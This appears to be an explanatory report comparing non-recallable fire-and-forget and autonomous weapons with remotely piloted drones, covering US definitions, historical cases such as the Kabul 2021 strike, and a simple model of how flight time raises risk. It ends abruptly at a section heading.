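# Long-range autonomous weapons that cannot be recalled, compared with remotely piloted drones

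## What separates a fire-and-forget weapon from a remotely piloted drone?

A fire-and-forget weapon is a guided weapon that needs no further human input after launch to reach its target. The crew loads the target's position or description and fires. The weapon then steers itself using its own navigation and often a *seeker*, an onboard sensor that finds and follows the target. Homing torpedoes, most anti-ship missiles and many cruise missiles work this way. A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies over a *data link*, a radio, satellite, cellular or cable connection that carries commands to the aircraft and sensor pictures back. A person also uses this link to release the drone's weapons. The standard example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American aircraft armed with missiles and bombs. Its crew sits in a ground station, often thousands of kilometres away.

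The difference matters most when circumstances change during the flight, such as when a ceasefire takes effect or a bus stops beside the target. The crew of a Reaper drone can hold fire and fly the aircraft home, but the people who launched a cruise missile without a data link can't stop or divert it. *Recall* means that people stop, divert or disarm a weapon after launch and before it strikes. The weapon doesn't have to return, which few missiles can do.

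Being able to recall a weapon requires people and bandwidth. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the crew for a single small drone strike in Ukraine at three to six people: a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most such drones crash or drift off course.

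Both kinds of weapon are called "drones", so the name alone doesn't identify which kind a weapon is. A *one-way attack drone* has a built-in warhead and destroys itself on its target, usually at coordinates that someone entered before launch. It operates more like a slow, cheap cruise missile than like a Reaper. A *loitering munition* circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives on the target. Some loitering munitions have an operator who watches through a camera the whole time, and others have none.

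### Target selection, recall and flight time

Engineers can separately vary who selects a weapon's target, whether anyone can recall the weapon, and how long it flies after the last human decision, but public debate about "killer robots" tends to conflate the three.

A person can pick a specific target, such as a particular bridge or frigate, before the weapon attacks, or the machine can pick one after launch by matching what its sensors detect to a stored description. Some weapons combine the two methods. With the CBU-105, an American bomb that entered service in 1999, the aircrew chooses a group of armoured vehicles, and the bomb scatters 40 small charges over the group, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find its own vehicle.

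It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a person or the weapon selected the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) discusses the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that government forces used in Libya's second civil war. A 2021 United Nations report described attacks on convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this. Sometimes the hardware allows either arrangement, and the rules of use determine who selects the target. The American company Anduril's Altius drone could plausibly run a whole attack by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve each engagement.

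A weapon can be recalled only if it has a receiver and some way to act on the command, and if the signal gets through. So a weapon that is recallable at launch can become a fire-and-forget weapon on the way. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the targets on their screens, but according to Just Security each quadcopter carried enough onboard software to continue if it lost the radio signal.

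It is more useful to measure flight time from the last decision a person makes about the attack than to count total time in the air. A Reaper can stay up for most of a day, but its crew decides whether to strike at the end, so only the missile's short flight follows that decision. When a one-way drone flies for six hours to preset coordinates, the whole flight comes after the last human decision.

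A weapon can be impossible to recall without choosing its own targets, and it can choose targets while remaining under human control. Armed forces have used homing torpedoes and missiles that "cannot be recalled once launched" since the Second World War, according to the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), but a human still decides what those weapons should destroy. Conversely, more than 30 countries defend ships, vehicles or bases with systems that can select and engage incoming threats while a person watches and can intervene, according to the same source.

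### The American categories

Most of the literature starts from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Lundgren and Wood use it as their example of what they call the standard view, which they also attribute to the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The wording may change, because CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, but as of early October no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are the ones to use.

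The glossary defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ..." An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is a subtype designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

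The third of these definitions covers fire-and-forget weapons by name. The Department of Defense classes homing munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the chosen targets in its "acquisition basket", the area of sea, land or sky it can cover at that moment. Before firing an anti-ship missile, for example, the crew determines an enemy frigate's position, course and speed and works out where it will be when the missile arrives. They set the seeker to switch on close to that point and check that no other vessel is likely to be nearby. If they've done this well, the first ship the seeker detects is the frigate they chose.

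Under this definition, a missile's category depends on how people use it as well as on how it is built. If the same missile were fired down a crowded strait with its seeker on from the start, it might home on a tanker, which would be hard to call a target an operator had selected. The definition gives no figure for how probable a correct match must be. Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends only on target selection, not on whether anyone can recall it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode counts as autonomous even though its crew can switch it off within seconds, while a homing missile that nobody can stop counts as semi-autonomous. The ability to intervene matters only within the autonomous category, where it separates operator-supervised systems from the rest.

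The glossary defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it. This is separate from the autonomy categories, which describe what a weapon may do without an operator. The directive covers armed platforms that are remotely operated as well as those with people on board. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones.

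Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which is harder to apply when flight times are long. The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A general class, such as every tank of a given model, does not qualify. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Delay can thus make a specific human choice vague and move a weapon from semi-autonomous toward autonomous without any change to its software.

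Lundgren and Wood argue that the American definition of "autonomous weapon system" is so broad that it includes anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions, and even landmines, many of which have been in service for decades. That is a fair reading of the definition alone, but it is less convincing for the whole directive, which excludes mines from its scope. The directive's homing-munition clause also seems to cover an anti-radiation missile that a pilot fires at a radar he has already detected. Their reading is much stronger if he fires the missile toward an area where a radar might switch on.

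### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses different terms, based on the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in the loop*, the system performs a step, then waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human *on the loop*, the system continues by itself while a person watches and can abort. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

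Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised one. This works for a Reaper but not for a fire-and-forget missile, because a person is in the loop when choosing the missile's target and out of the loop from launch to impact. The loop terms use one scale for both target selection and recall, so a homing missile falls at opposite ends depending on which the speaker means. The Pentagon avoids these terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, observed that "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, and the 2023 directive doesn't use it either.

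### Seven weapons compared

The table compares seven weapons on the three properties. HARM is an American missile that aircraft fire at air-defence radars. Harpy and Harop are Israeli loitering munitions. Harpy homes in on radar emissions, and Harop adds a camera and a link to an operator. Storm Shadow is an Anglo-French cruise missile launched from aircraft, and Tomahawk Block IV is an American cruise missile launched from ships and submarines. The Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers since 2022, represents one-way attack drones. Flight times are order-of-magnitude estimates for a long-range shot.

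| Weapon | Who selects the target | Recall after launch | Flight after the last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | The crew, during the mission | Yes, while the link holds | Seconds (its missile or bomb) |
| HARM | Normally the aircrew, from radars they have detected | No | Minutes |
| Harpy | The weapon, from radar signals that match its library | No | Hours |
| Harop | An operator, during the flight | Yes, including an abort function | Seconds (the final dive) |
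| Storm Shadow | Planners, before launch | No | Tens of minutes |
| Tomahawk Block IV | Planners before launch, or controllers during the flight | Yes, over a satellite link | An hour or two, if nobody uses the link |
| Shahed-type drone | Planners, before launch | No, in the basic version | Hours |

Of the seven weapons, only Harpy might meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous, and the other six, used as the table describes, attack targets a person has chosen. The definition comes from a directive that binds only American forces, so for foreign weapons it is only a basis for comparison. Sorting by recall groups the weapons differently, since HARM, Harpy, Storm Shadow and the Shahed cannot be recalled, while the Reaper, Harop and Tomahawk can. Storm Shadow and Tomahawk do nearly the same job and fall in the same American category,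 but people can redirect only Tomahawk in flight. The Shahed, usually called a drone, has the same profile as Storm Shadow with a longer flight. Harpy and Harop, closely related weapons from the same Israeli manufacturer, differ on all three properties.

### From the homing torpedo to the search weapon

In the oldest of these combinations, a person chooses the target, the flight is short and the weapon cannot be recalled. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) starts its American examples in May 1943 with the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft dropped against German submarines attacking Atlantic convoys. Underwater microphones around its midsection picked up the sound of the submarine, and the torpedo steered toward it. In 1945 the US Navy applied the same idea to the Bat, a glide bomb that found ships with its own radar. The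 heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile first saw combat in 1958, and satellite-guided bombs and missiles followed from the Gulf War of 1991 onward. Work also lists the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, a looser use of "fire-and-forget" than most, since someone has to keep a laser on the target.

Weapons that pick their own targets came later and in smaller numbers. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep seabed. It listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a match. Work rates its risk of hitting the wrong thing as extremely low. Civilians don't travel at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. The Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis, both from the 1980s, have an automatic mode that can select and engage incoming aircraft and missiles,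 but their crews can take back control.

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s travelled to the area it would search. A ship fired it along a bearing toward an enemy vessel. If it found nothing at the estimated range, it flew a radar search pattern over the area that the vessel could have reached at top speed since launch. The missile was never used in combat and is no longer in service. Harpy followed in the early 1990s. The most recent possible example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can find, select and attack targets without an operator, but there is little independent confirmation of this. In its assessment, CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that no one has yet fielded a system that does everything by itself from start to finish.

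The American weapon that bears most directly on recall, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), never entered service. The Pentagon developed it after the 1991 war to hunt mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly out 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles, and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but according to Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, the department's leaders declined to field it. They judged that it carried too high a risk of *unintended engagements*, which are attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to hit. They worried most about larger search areas and longer missions. Work thinks a data link would have solved the problem, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. He offers the episode as proof of American restraint, and weapons programmes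 seldom end for a single reason. Even so, the concerns he reports cover all three properties: the weapon would choose its own targets, it would do so over a wide area for a long time, and nobody could recall it.

Each property creates a different problem. When the weapon selects its own target, nobody knows at launch exactly what it will hit, so nobody can check that object beforehand. A long flight gives the target area time to change and takes a searching weapon past more objects that might match its target library. If the weapon can't be recalled, people can't use anything they learn after launch to stop it. A mistaken Storm Shadow strike at least hits a place that someone examined, and a crew can intervene when Aegis makes a false match.

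Armed forces have long accepted weapons with only one of these properties. An AIM-9 can't be recalled, but a pilot picks its target and it flies for only seconds. Aegis in automatic mode selects targets itself, but under supervision and at short range. A Tomahawk Block IV flies for an hour or more, but people choose its target and can change it during the flight. The hazard is greatest when a weapon selects its own target, can't be recalled and flies for a long time, as Harpy does and LOCAAS would have done.

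## What can a human supervisor still do after launch?

A Reaper's crew can recall the aircraft at almost any point in a mission, but after they fire a missile, they have only seconds to change where it lands. So even with the standard example of a remotely piloted weapon, people can do very little in the final stage.

### A Reaper strike from take-off to impact

Two crews usually share a drone mission. According to *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet from the US 919th Special Operations Wing, a crew near the runway handles take-off and landing, while a crew in the continental United States flies the rest over a satellite link. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator works the cameras and the targeting laser. Intelligence analysts, commanders and sometimes the troops who asked for the strike watch the same video elsewhere.

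Video and commands take time to travel between a drone and its remote pilot. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach it and come back down, and encryption, video compression and ground relays add more. An archived Wikipedia article, *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper*, says a command takes 1.2 seconds to reach the aircraft, which is plausible but not an official figure. If the video takes as long to come back and a person needs half a second to react, nearly three seconds pass between an event on the ground and the aircraft's response. A test manager quoted in Defense Advancement's *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Tested with Upgraded SATCOM* said that an upgraded satellite system cuts the transmission time by a factor of 10, which would make human reaction time the larger part of the delay.

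Before firing, the crew identifies the target, looks for bystanders and gets clearance from someone with the authority to approve the strike. Clearance doesn't oblige them to fire. The Conversation's *Killing with drones is not easy* describes a British Reaper crew over Afghanistan who had clearance and were about to release a weapon when the sensor operator thought he glimpsed another person at the edge of the picture. The pilot had seen nothing, but they discussed it and called off the attack. A strike is easiest to stop before release, because the weapon is still on the aircraft and waiting does little harm unless the target gets away.

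What the crew can do after release depends on how the weapon finds its target. Reapers often fire the Hellfire missile, whose laser-guided version homes in on a spot of laser light that someone holds on the target. If the sensor operator moves the spot, the missile follows it. Crews call a deliberate diversion like this a "shift cold". The BBC's *How "shift cold" works* relays a US Department of Defense account of a shift cold on 9 September 2015, when an uncrewed aircraft released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria. A motorcycle carrying civilians then approached the checkpoint, and the crew steered the weapon into an empty field nearby.

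The crew has little time to divert a laser-guided missile. If the missile averages 300 metres a second and starts six kilometres from its target, it flies for 20 seconds, and the delay takes up about three of them. In the remaining 17 seconds, the crew has to notice the problem, agree on it, find an empty place within the missile's reach and move the laser there smoothly enough that the seeker doesn't lose the spot. Near the end, the missile no longer has room to turn far. A Reaper can also carry bombs that steer to satellite coordinates, which the crew normally can't redirect after release.

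Weapons have often continued to the target in similar situations. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported two such strikes in one week in its *Statement on Possible Civilian Casualties in Syria* (2016). In each, what looked like a non-military vehicle drove into the target area after the aircraft had released its weapon. DVIDS, the US military's media service, published an account of a September 2015 strike near Sinjar, Iraq. The attackers released weapons at a suspected fighter on a motorcycle who had stopped at an intersection. Another vehicle approached while the weapons were in the air, and two civilians died. It's unclear whether drones or crewed aircraft carried out these three strikes, or whether anyone could have steered the weapons away.

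### When the link fails

A crew needs an uplink to command a remotely piloted drone and a downlink to see what it is doing. If the uplink fails, a Reaper flies its "emergency mission", a list of waypoints that the crew loaded earlier and that should bring it somewhere they can regain control. The emergency mission contains no targets, so a Reaper that loses contact doesn't attack anything by itself.

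A drone that loses its control link may not come home, though. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into a crash on 6 May 2017 describes how the lost-link procedure can go wrong. A landing crew took over a Reaper from a distant mission crew and tried to send it a new emergency route, but the aircraft never received it. Twenty minutes later, while the aircraft was on final approach, another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power and drowned out the downlink. The landing crew could no longer tell what their aircraft was doing. After about a minute they cut the uplink, as the procedure required, so that the aircraft would fly its emergency route.

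The aircraft flew the old route, which led away from the airfield, with its downlink transmitters off. The landing crew had already powered down the satellite modem, so the distant crew couldn't take over either. The aircraft didn't have enough fuel for the whole route and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. Nobody was hurt, and the loss was $10.3 million.

The Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, had similar failures. C4ISRNET's *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017 was due to signal loss* reports that one lost its satellite link and crashed in south-eastern Turkey without attempting its emergency mission. Another disappeared after losing its video and command links. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*, its crew asked radar stations and a fighter to look for it along the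 preset route, but nobody found the aircraft or a crash site. A third Predator flew toward a wrong waypoint until it hit the ground. A U.S. Air Force investigation concluded that a memory fault had probably corrupted its emergency mission.

These failures destroyed aircraft, but none caused a mistaken attack. Losing the link normally ends a remotely piloted drone's attack, whether through a fault or enemy jamming. The designers of the Spiderweb quadcopters instead chose to let the attack continue after the link was lost.

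### Weapons with a partial recall

Some expendable weapons let people call off an attack until late in the flight. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions from public sources and reports that manufacturers advertise most such weapons with a two-way data link and an "abort/wave-off" function, so that the operator can stop a strike if conditions change. These are largely sales claims, and Bode and Watts warn that the shortage of public data limits what anyone can conclude about operators' control in practice.

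If something looks wrong during Harop's dive, the operator can abort, send the munition back up to circle and try again while fuel lasts. The video has to reach the operator, and the abort command has to reach the munition, while it still has enough height to pull out. A munition diving at 100 metres a second from 1,000 metres would hit in 10 seconds, so the last chance to abort comes several seconds before impact.

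Switchblade is a family of American loitering munitions, the smallest of which a soldier can carry and launch from a tube. The soldier watches its video on a portable control unit and can call off the attack, or "wave off", during the final approach. This also requires a working two-way link, and hills, buildings or jamming can block a small ground radio. The operator is also likely to be close to the fighting, perhaps under fire, with less help than a Reaper crew has. After a wave-off, the munition is normally still lost, and it will come down somewhere.

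The Tomahawk Block IV's long flight gives controllers more time to intervene. They can use its satellite link to redirect it to an alternative target or new coordinates until it is too close to the original target to turn away, or too short of fuel to reach the new one. A Tomahawk covers roughly 15 kilometres a minute, so an order that arrives a minute late may arrive after the strike. The missile can't land, so to call off the attack altogether, controllers must send it somewhere harmless.

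Redirecting a Tomahawk also depends on information from elsewhere. A Harop operator can spot a school bus near the target through the munition's own camera. Tomahawk controllers don't steer the missile by live video, so they won't know that a bus has arrived unless a drone, a satellite or a person is watching the target. If the strike order is cancelled, they can redirect the missile without seeing the target.

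### Patriot, 2003

An abort command is only useful if somebody sees a reason to give it. In automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and the operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. Patriot units nevertheless shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both shootings. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's later effort to keep its operators alert.

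Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any further shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The second shooting happened under this new arrangement, in which the extra human step gave the crews another chance to misunderstand their own system. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew toward the false track, switched on its seeker as it got close, and locked onto the F-18.

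An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. It thought the evidence available at the time justified stopping. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F-18, since the system had classified the target as a ballistic missile. Even if the board was right that the clues were there, the crew had only seconds to find them, and their training and commanders had taught them to trust the display.

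Hawley thinks this is a general problem with supervision, because people are poor at watching a system that nearly always works, and long periods without incident make them less likely to check it. When something does go wrong, they have to work out what is happening before they can intervene. Hawley says that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He still supports heavy automation against a mass missile attack, when people couldn't keep up. Patriot crews now train to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 he judged their training still too short.

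### Kabul, 2021

Longer observation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American Reaper fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces were expecting another attack after a bombing at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, gave the official timeline at a press briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command and Pentagon* (2021).

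According to intelligence reports, the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla, and its planners were linked to a particular compound. As many as six Reapers watched the compound that morning. At 8:52 a Corolla arrived and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed it for eight hours. The men stopped at a building that, as the military later learned, housed an aid organisation's office, and in the afternoon they loaded the boot with objects the watchers took for explosives. When the car pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the team saw a man approach it and took him for an accomplice. The missile hit at 4:53 p.m., two minutes after the car arrived. The team had chosen that moment partly because they thought striking a parked car posed less risk to civilians.

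McKenzie said this "was not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he blamed extreme time pressure, which had left no chance to study the normal pattern of life around the target. Both statements can be true, because the team had a whole day to watch the car but only a couple of minutes to check the courtyard.

Over eight hours, the strike team in Qatar interpreted what it saw to fit what it already believed. The Air Force inspector general interviewed 29 people, including 22 directly involved in the strike. He found that the team had made a series of assumptions and that those he interviewed had sincerely believed them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. A former drone sensor operator told Coffee or Die, a magazine about military life, that several people had watched every engagement he took part in, and he couldn't understand how this strike had failed. But extra observers add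 little protection when they all start from the same intelligence and see the same images.

Two other failures differed because evidence that could have stopped the attack existed. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* reports that video from two minutes before launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed the child in real time. After launch, the CIA warned that civilians were probably there, possibly including children inside the car. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, cites three unnamed sources for this and says the warning came seconds before impact. To use the warning, someone would have had to pass it to the crew, and the crew would have had to find an empty place to put the missile in a built-up part of the city.

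A supervisor who can stop a weapon may not be the person who knows that it should stop. In an earlier drone strike that killed American troops in Afghanistan, information that might have prevented the strike was also available. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* recounts that the pilot saw flashes of gunfire and was sure he was looking at the enemy. An analyst in Indiana, watching the same video, noticed that the shots were going away from the Marines under attack. Other Marines, at a base 12 miles from the firefight, were responsible for deciding whether to call in a missile.

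### Is monitoring until impact worth having?

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people put too much faith in human supervision of a weapon in flight. If "meaningful human control" requires someone to monitor a weapon until impact, she says, that person is likely to make mistakes. A camera in the weapon's nose may give the operator a short time to move the aim point or abandon the target, but the operator must absorb a lot of information and make a life-or-death decision in that time. An operator who flies the weapon remotely is out of danger but still faces time pressure and bias.

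In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a second controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. Trained people controlled every step, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown.

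Cummings would focus human effort before launch, with people certifying which targets are legitimate and under what conditions, and engineers proving in testing that a weapon recognises targets and responds to unexpected events better than a person would. She thinks Tomahawk already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. She says mistakes with fire-and-forget weapons of this kind happen only when a person picks the wrong target or enters the wrong data.

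That last claim leaves out what can happen during the flight. A planner can be right about a bridge at noon and still hit a bus crossing it at one o'clock, and certification before launch cannot reveal that bus. Her criticism also doesn't show that late monitoring is useless. Under exactly the conditions she describes, the crew near Shaddadi used a short window to keep a weapon away from civilians. If an operator misses such a chance, the weapon usually hits what it would have hit without supervision, so even an unreliable supervisor can prevent some deaths.

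The option to abort an attack after launch may make people less careful beforehand. A commander who expects to be able to stop a weapon may launch it on weaker evidence, and a supervisor may assume that someone else has already checked. Operators can also wrongly call off justified attacks. It is hard to say how often any of this happens. There are too few public cases to give a success rate, and they are a skewed sample, because civilian deaths can lead to an investigation while a missile that lands in an empty field usually attracts no attention. The evidence best supports treating a late chance to stop as a useful backup that commanders shouldn't count on when they decide whether to launch.

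### Which mistakes can recall correct?

A withdrawn order is the easiest case because nobody has to interpret a blurred picture under pressure. If a ceasefire takes effect or headquarters discovers that it sent the wrong coordinates, the message has to reach the controllers, and their command has to reach the weapon in time. Recall is much more useful in such cases for a Tomahawk with an hour left to fly than for a Hellfire with ten seconds left.

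Someone also has to see when the situation at the target changes. The motorcycle near Shaddadi was a good case for recall because it was visible and plainly not part of the target, and there was an empty field nearby. The law of war can require attackers to cancel an attack in such circumstances, but they may lack the time or the means to do so.

Recall can also correct a mistake that was there from the start, if it is visible and somebody is looking for it. The child in the Kabul courtyard was on the video, and a crew member who had noticed could have held fire. Training and a willingness to doubt the picture make the most difference in such cases. The British crew stopped because of something that only one of them thought he had seen.

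Being able to recall a weapon is almost no help when everyone watching shares the same false belief. The people following the Corolla could have called off the strike at any time in eight hours, but each new observation made them more confident. Cummings gives another example from 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Faulty maps and a poor review had led planners to mistake the embassy for a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. A live camera on the bomb probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the aircrew would have seen a building where they expected one.

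## Why do range and flight time make the loss of recall more dangerous?

Suppose a fast missile and a slow attack drone leave the same place to attack the same ship. They carry the same seeker and warhead, and nobody can recall either one. The drone is more dangerous to everyone else at sea because it takes longer to arrive. A simple model with illustrative figures shows where the extra danger comes from.

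### Searching for a ship that has moved

A patrol aircraft reports an enemy ship 450 kilometres away and then loses sight of it. The ship can sail at 30 km/h, and nobody knows which way it will go. After time *t* at speed *v*, it may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of *vt* and an area of π*v*²*t*².

A missile flying at 900 km/h covers 450 kilometres in half an hour. The ship can move up to 15 kilometres in that time, so the missile has to search about 707 square kilometres. A drone flying at 180 km/h needs two and a half hours, during which the ship can move up to 75 kilometres, so the drone has to search about 17,700 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the flight time, so a flight five times as long makes the area 25 times as large.

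If there is one other ship per 1,000 square kilometres, the missile could come across an average of 0.7 wrong targets in its circle, and the drone could come across 17.7. A weapon with one warhead can hit only one of them, and a good seeker would reject most. If the seeker mistakes one other ship in a hundred for its target, and the weapon examines every ship in the circle, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.7% for the missile and 16% for the drone.

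The drone is also less likely to find the right ship. If each weapon's seeker covers a strip of sea 20 kilometres wide, the missile sweeps its whole circle in under three minutes. The drone sweeps 3,600 square kilometres an hour, but its circle is growing by about 14,000 square kilometres an hour when the drone arrives. In two hours of searching, the drone would pass about seven other ships and have roughly a one in five chance of finding its target.

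The model overstates the effect of flight time in some ways. Ships rarely run at full speed in a random direction, and a planner who knows the ship's course can narrow the search. The ratio of the drone's search area to the missile's also falls from 25 to nine if the aircraft's report is already half an hour old at launch, because the drone then has to search about 25,400 square kilometres and the missile about 2,800.

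A data link would shrink the circle for either weapon. If someone sent the drone the ship's latest position six minutes before it arrived, the ship could have moved only three kilometres, and the search area would be 28 square kilometres. The same link could carry an order to stop. So without a link, people often can't call the weapon off or send it better information that would make calling it off unnecessary.

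### The order that should be withdrawn

An attack can also become wrong for reasons unrelated to the target's location. Two governments may agree on a ceasefire, or headquarters may learn that the ship has surrendered. If such events are modeled as occurring at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one during a flight of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

If λ is 0.02 per hour, or one withdrawn order for every 50 hours of flight, the chance that an order is withdrawn during the flight is about 1% for the missile and 4.9% for the drone. At low rates, this chance grows roughly in proportion to flight time, much more slowly than the search area does.

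| | Missile at 900 km/h | Drone at 180 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time over 450 km | 0.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Farthest the ship can move | 15 km | 75 km |
| Area to search | 707 km² | 17,700 km² |
| Other ships in that area | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| Chance that the order should be withdrawn in flight | 1% | 4.9% |

The value of λ is a guess, and it would vary widely in practice. In the middle of a long war, hardly any orders may need withdrawing. On a night when negotiators are close to a ceasefire, λ might be 0.5 per hour, and the chances would be 22% for the missile and 71% for the drone. The model also treats the rate as constant, although a commander who expects a ceasefire can delay the launch.

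A weapon aimed at fixed coordinates avoids the search problem. A bridge doesn't move, so its circle has no area, and the weapon can't mistake another bridge for it because it isn't looking for one. But the order to attack the bridge can still become wrong. At the original λ of 0.02, a drone that flies for six hours to a fixed target has an 11% chance of needing recall, more than twice the chance for the drone that hunts the ship. People can also move into the target area during the flight, so an attack that was acceptable at launch may no longer be.

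The danger of having no recall varies among long-range weapons. The risk from time in flight is modest for a Storm Shadow and larger for a Shahed-type drone aimed at a power station. A weapon that flies for hours and then looks for a moving target has that risk and also the risk of choosing the wrong target.

### HARM and Harpy

The closest real comparison is between HARM and Harpy, which attack the same kind of radar. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts HARM's flight at about four and a half minutes and Harpy's at more than two and a half hours in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives HARM's range as about 55 miles and Harpy's as more than 300 miles.

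HARM is useful only if the crew fires it at a known or likely radar, so they can consider whether that radar is worth attacking and whether it is in a town. A Harpy crew needs only a rough idea of where radars might be, so they have to judge whether it is acceptable to attack any radar in the area, including those nobody has found yet.

Scharre asks what would happen if each weapon's seeker began to mistake friendly or civilian equipment for enemy radars. HARM could attack that equipment only if it was in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker was active, while Harpy has about 33 times as long to come across it. Most of the extra danger comes from the weapon roaming rather than the target moving, so the area searched grows roughly in proportion to time, and the squared term in the ship model doesn't apply.

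A single Harpy can hit only one wrong target, and its operators can stop launching more, but Scharre notes that they may be unable to recall the ones already in the air. A recoverable drone that carried several missiles and chose its own radar targets could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. He suggests that such a drone, which was hypothetical when he wrote, might stay in the air for eight to 24 hours.

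Harpy attacks air-defence radars, which reduces the risk. Few civilian objects transmit like these radars, so a given area probably contains far fewer possible wrong targets for Harpy than for a weapon that looks for trucks or people. Harpy is more likely to hit friendly radars, or those of countries outside the war, than civilian objects by mistake. Scharre similarly says that a weapon designed to attack people is inherently more hazardous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

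The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, doesn't separate these risks in its brochure *HARPY*, which calls the weapon both "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". The second label would fit HARM equally well, although HARM's operators know much more about what it will hit.

### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

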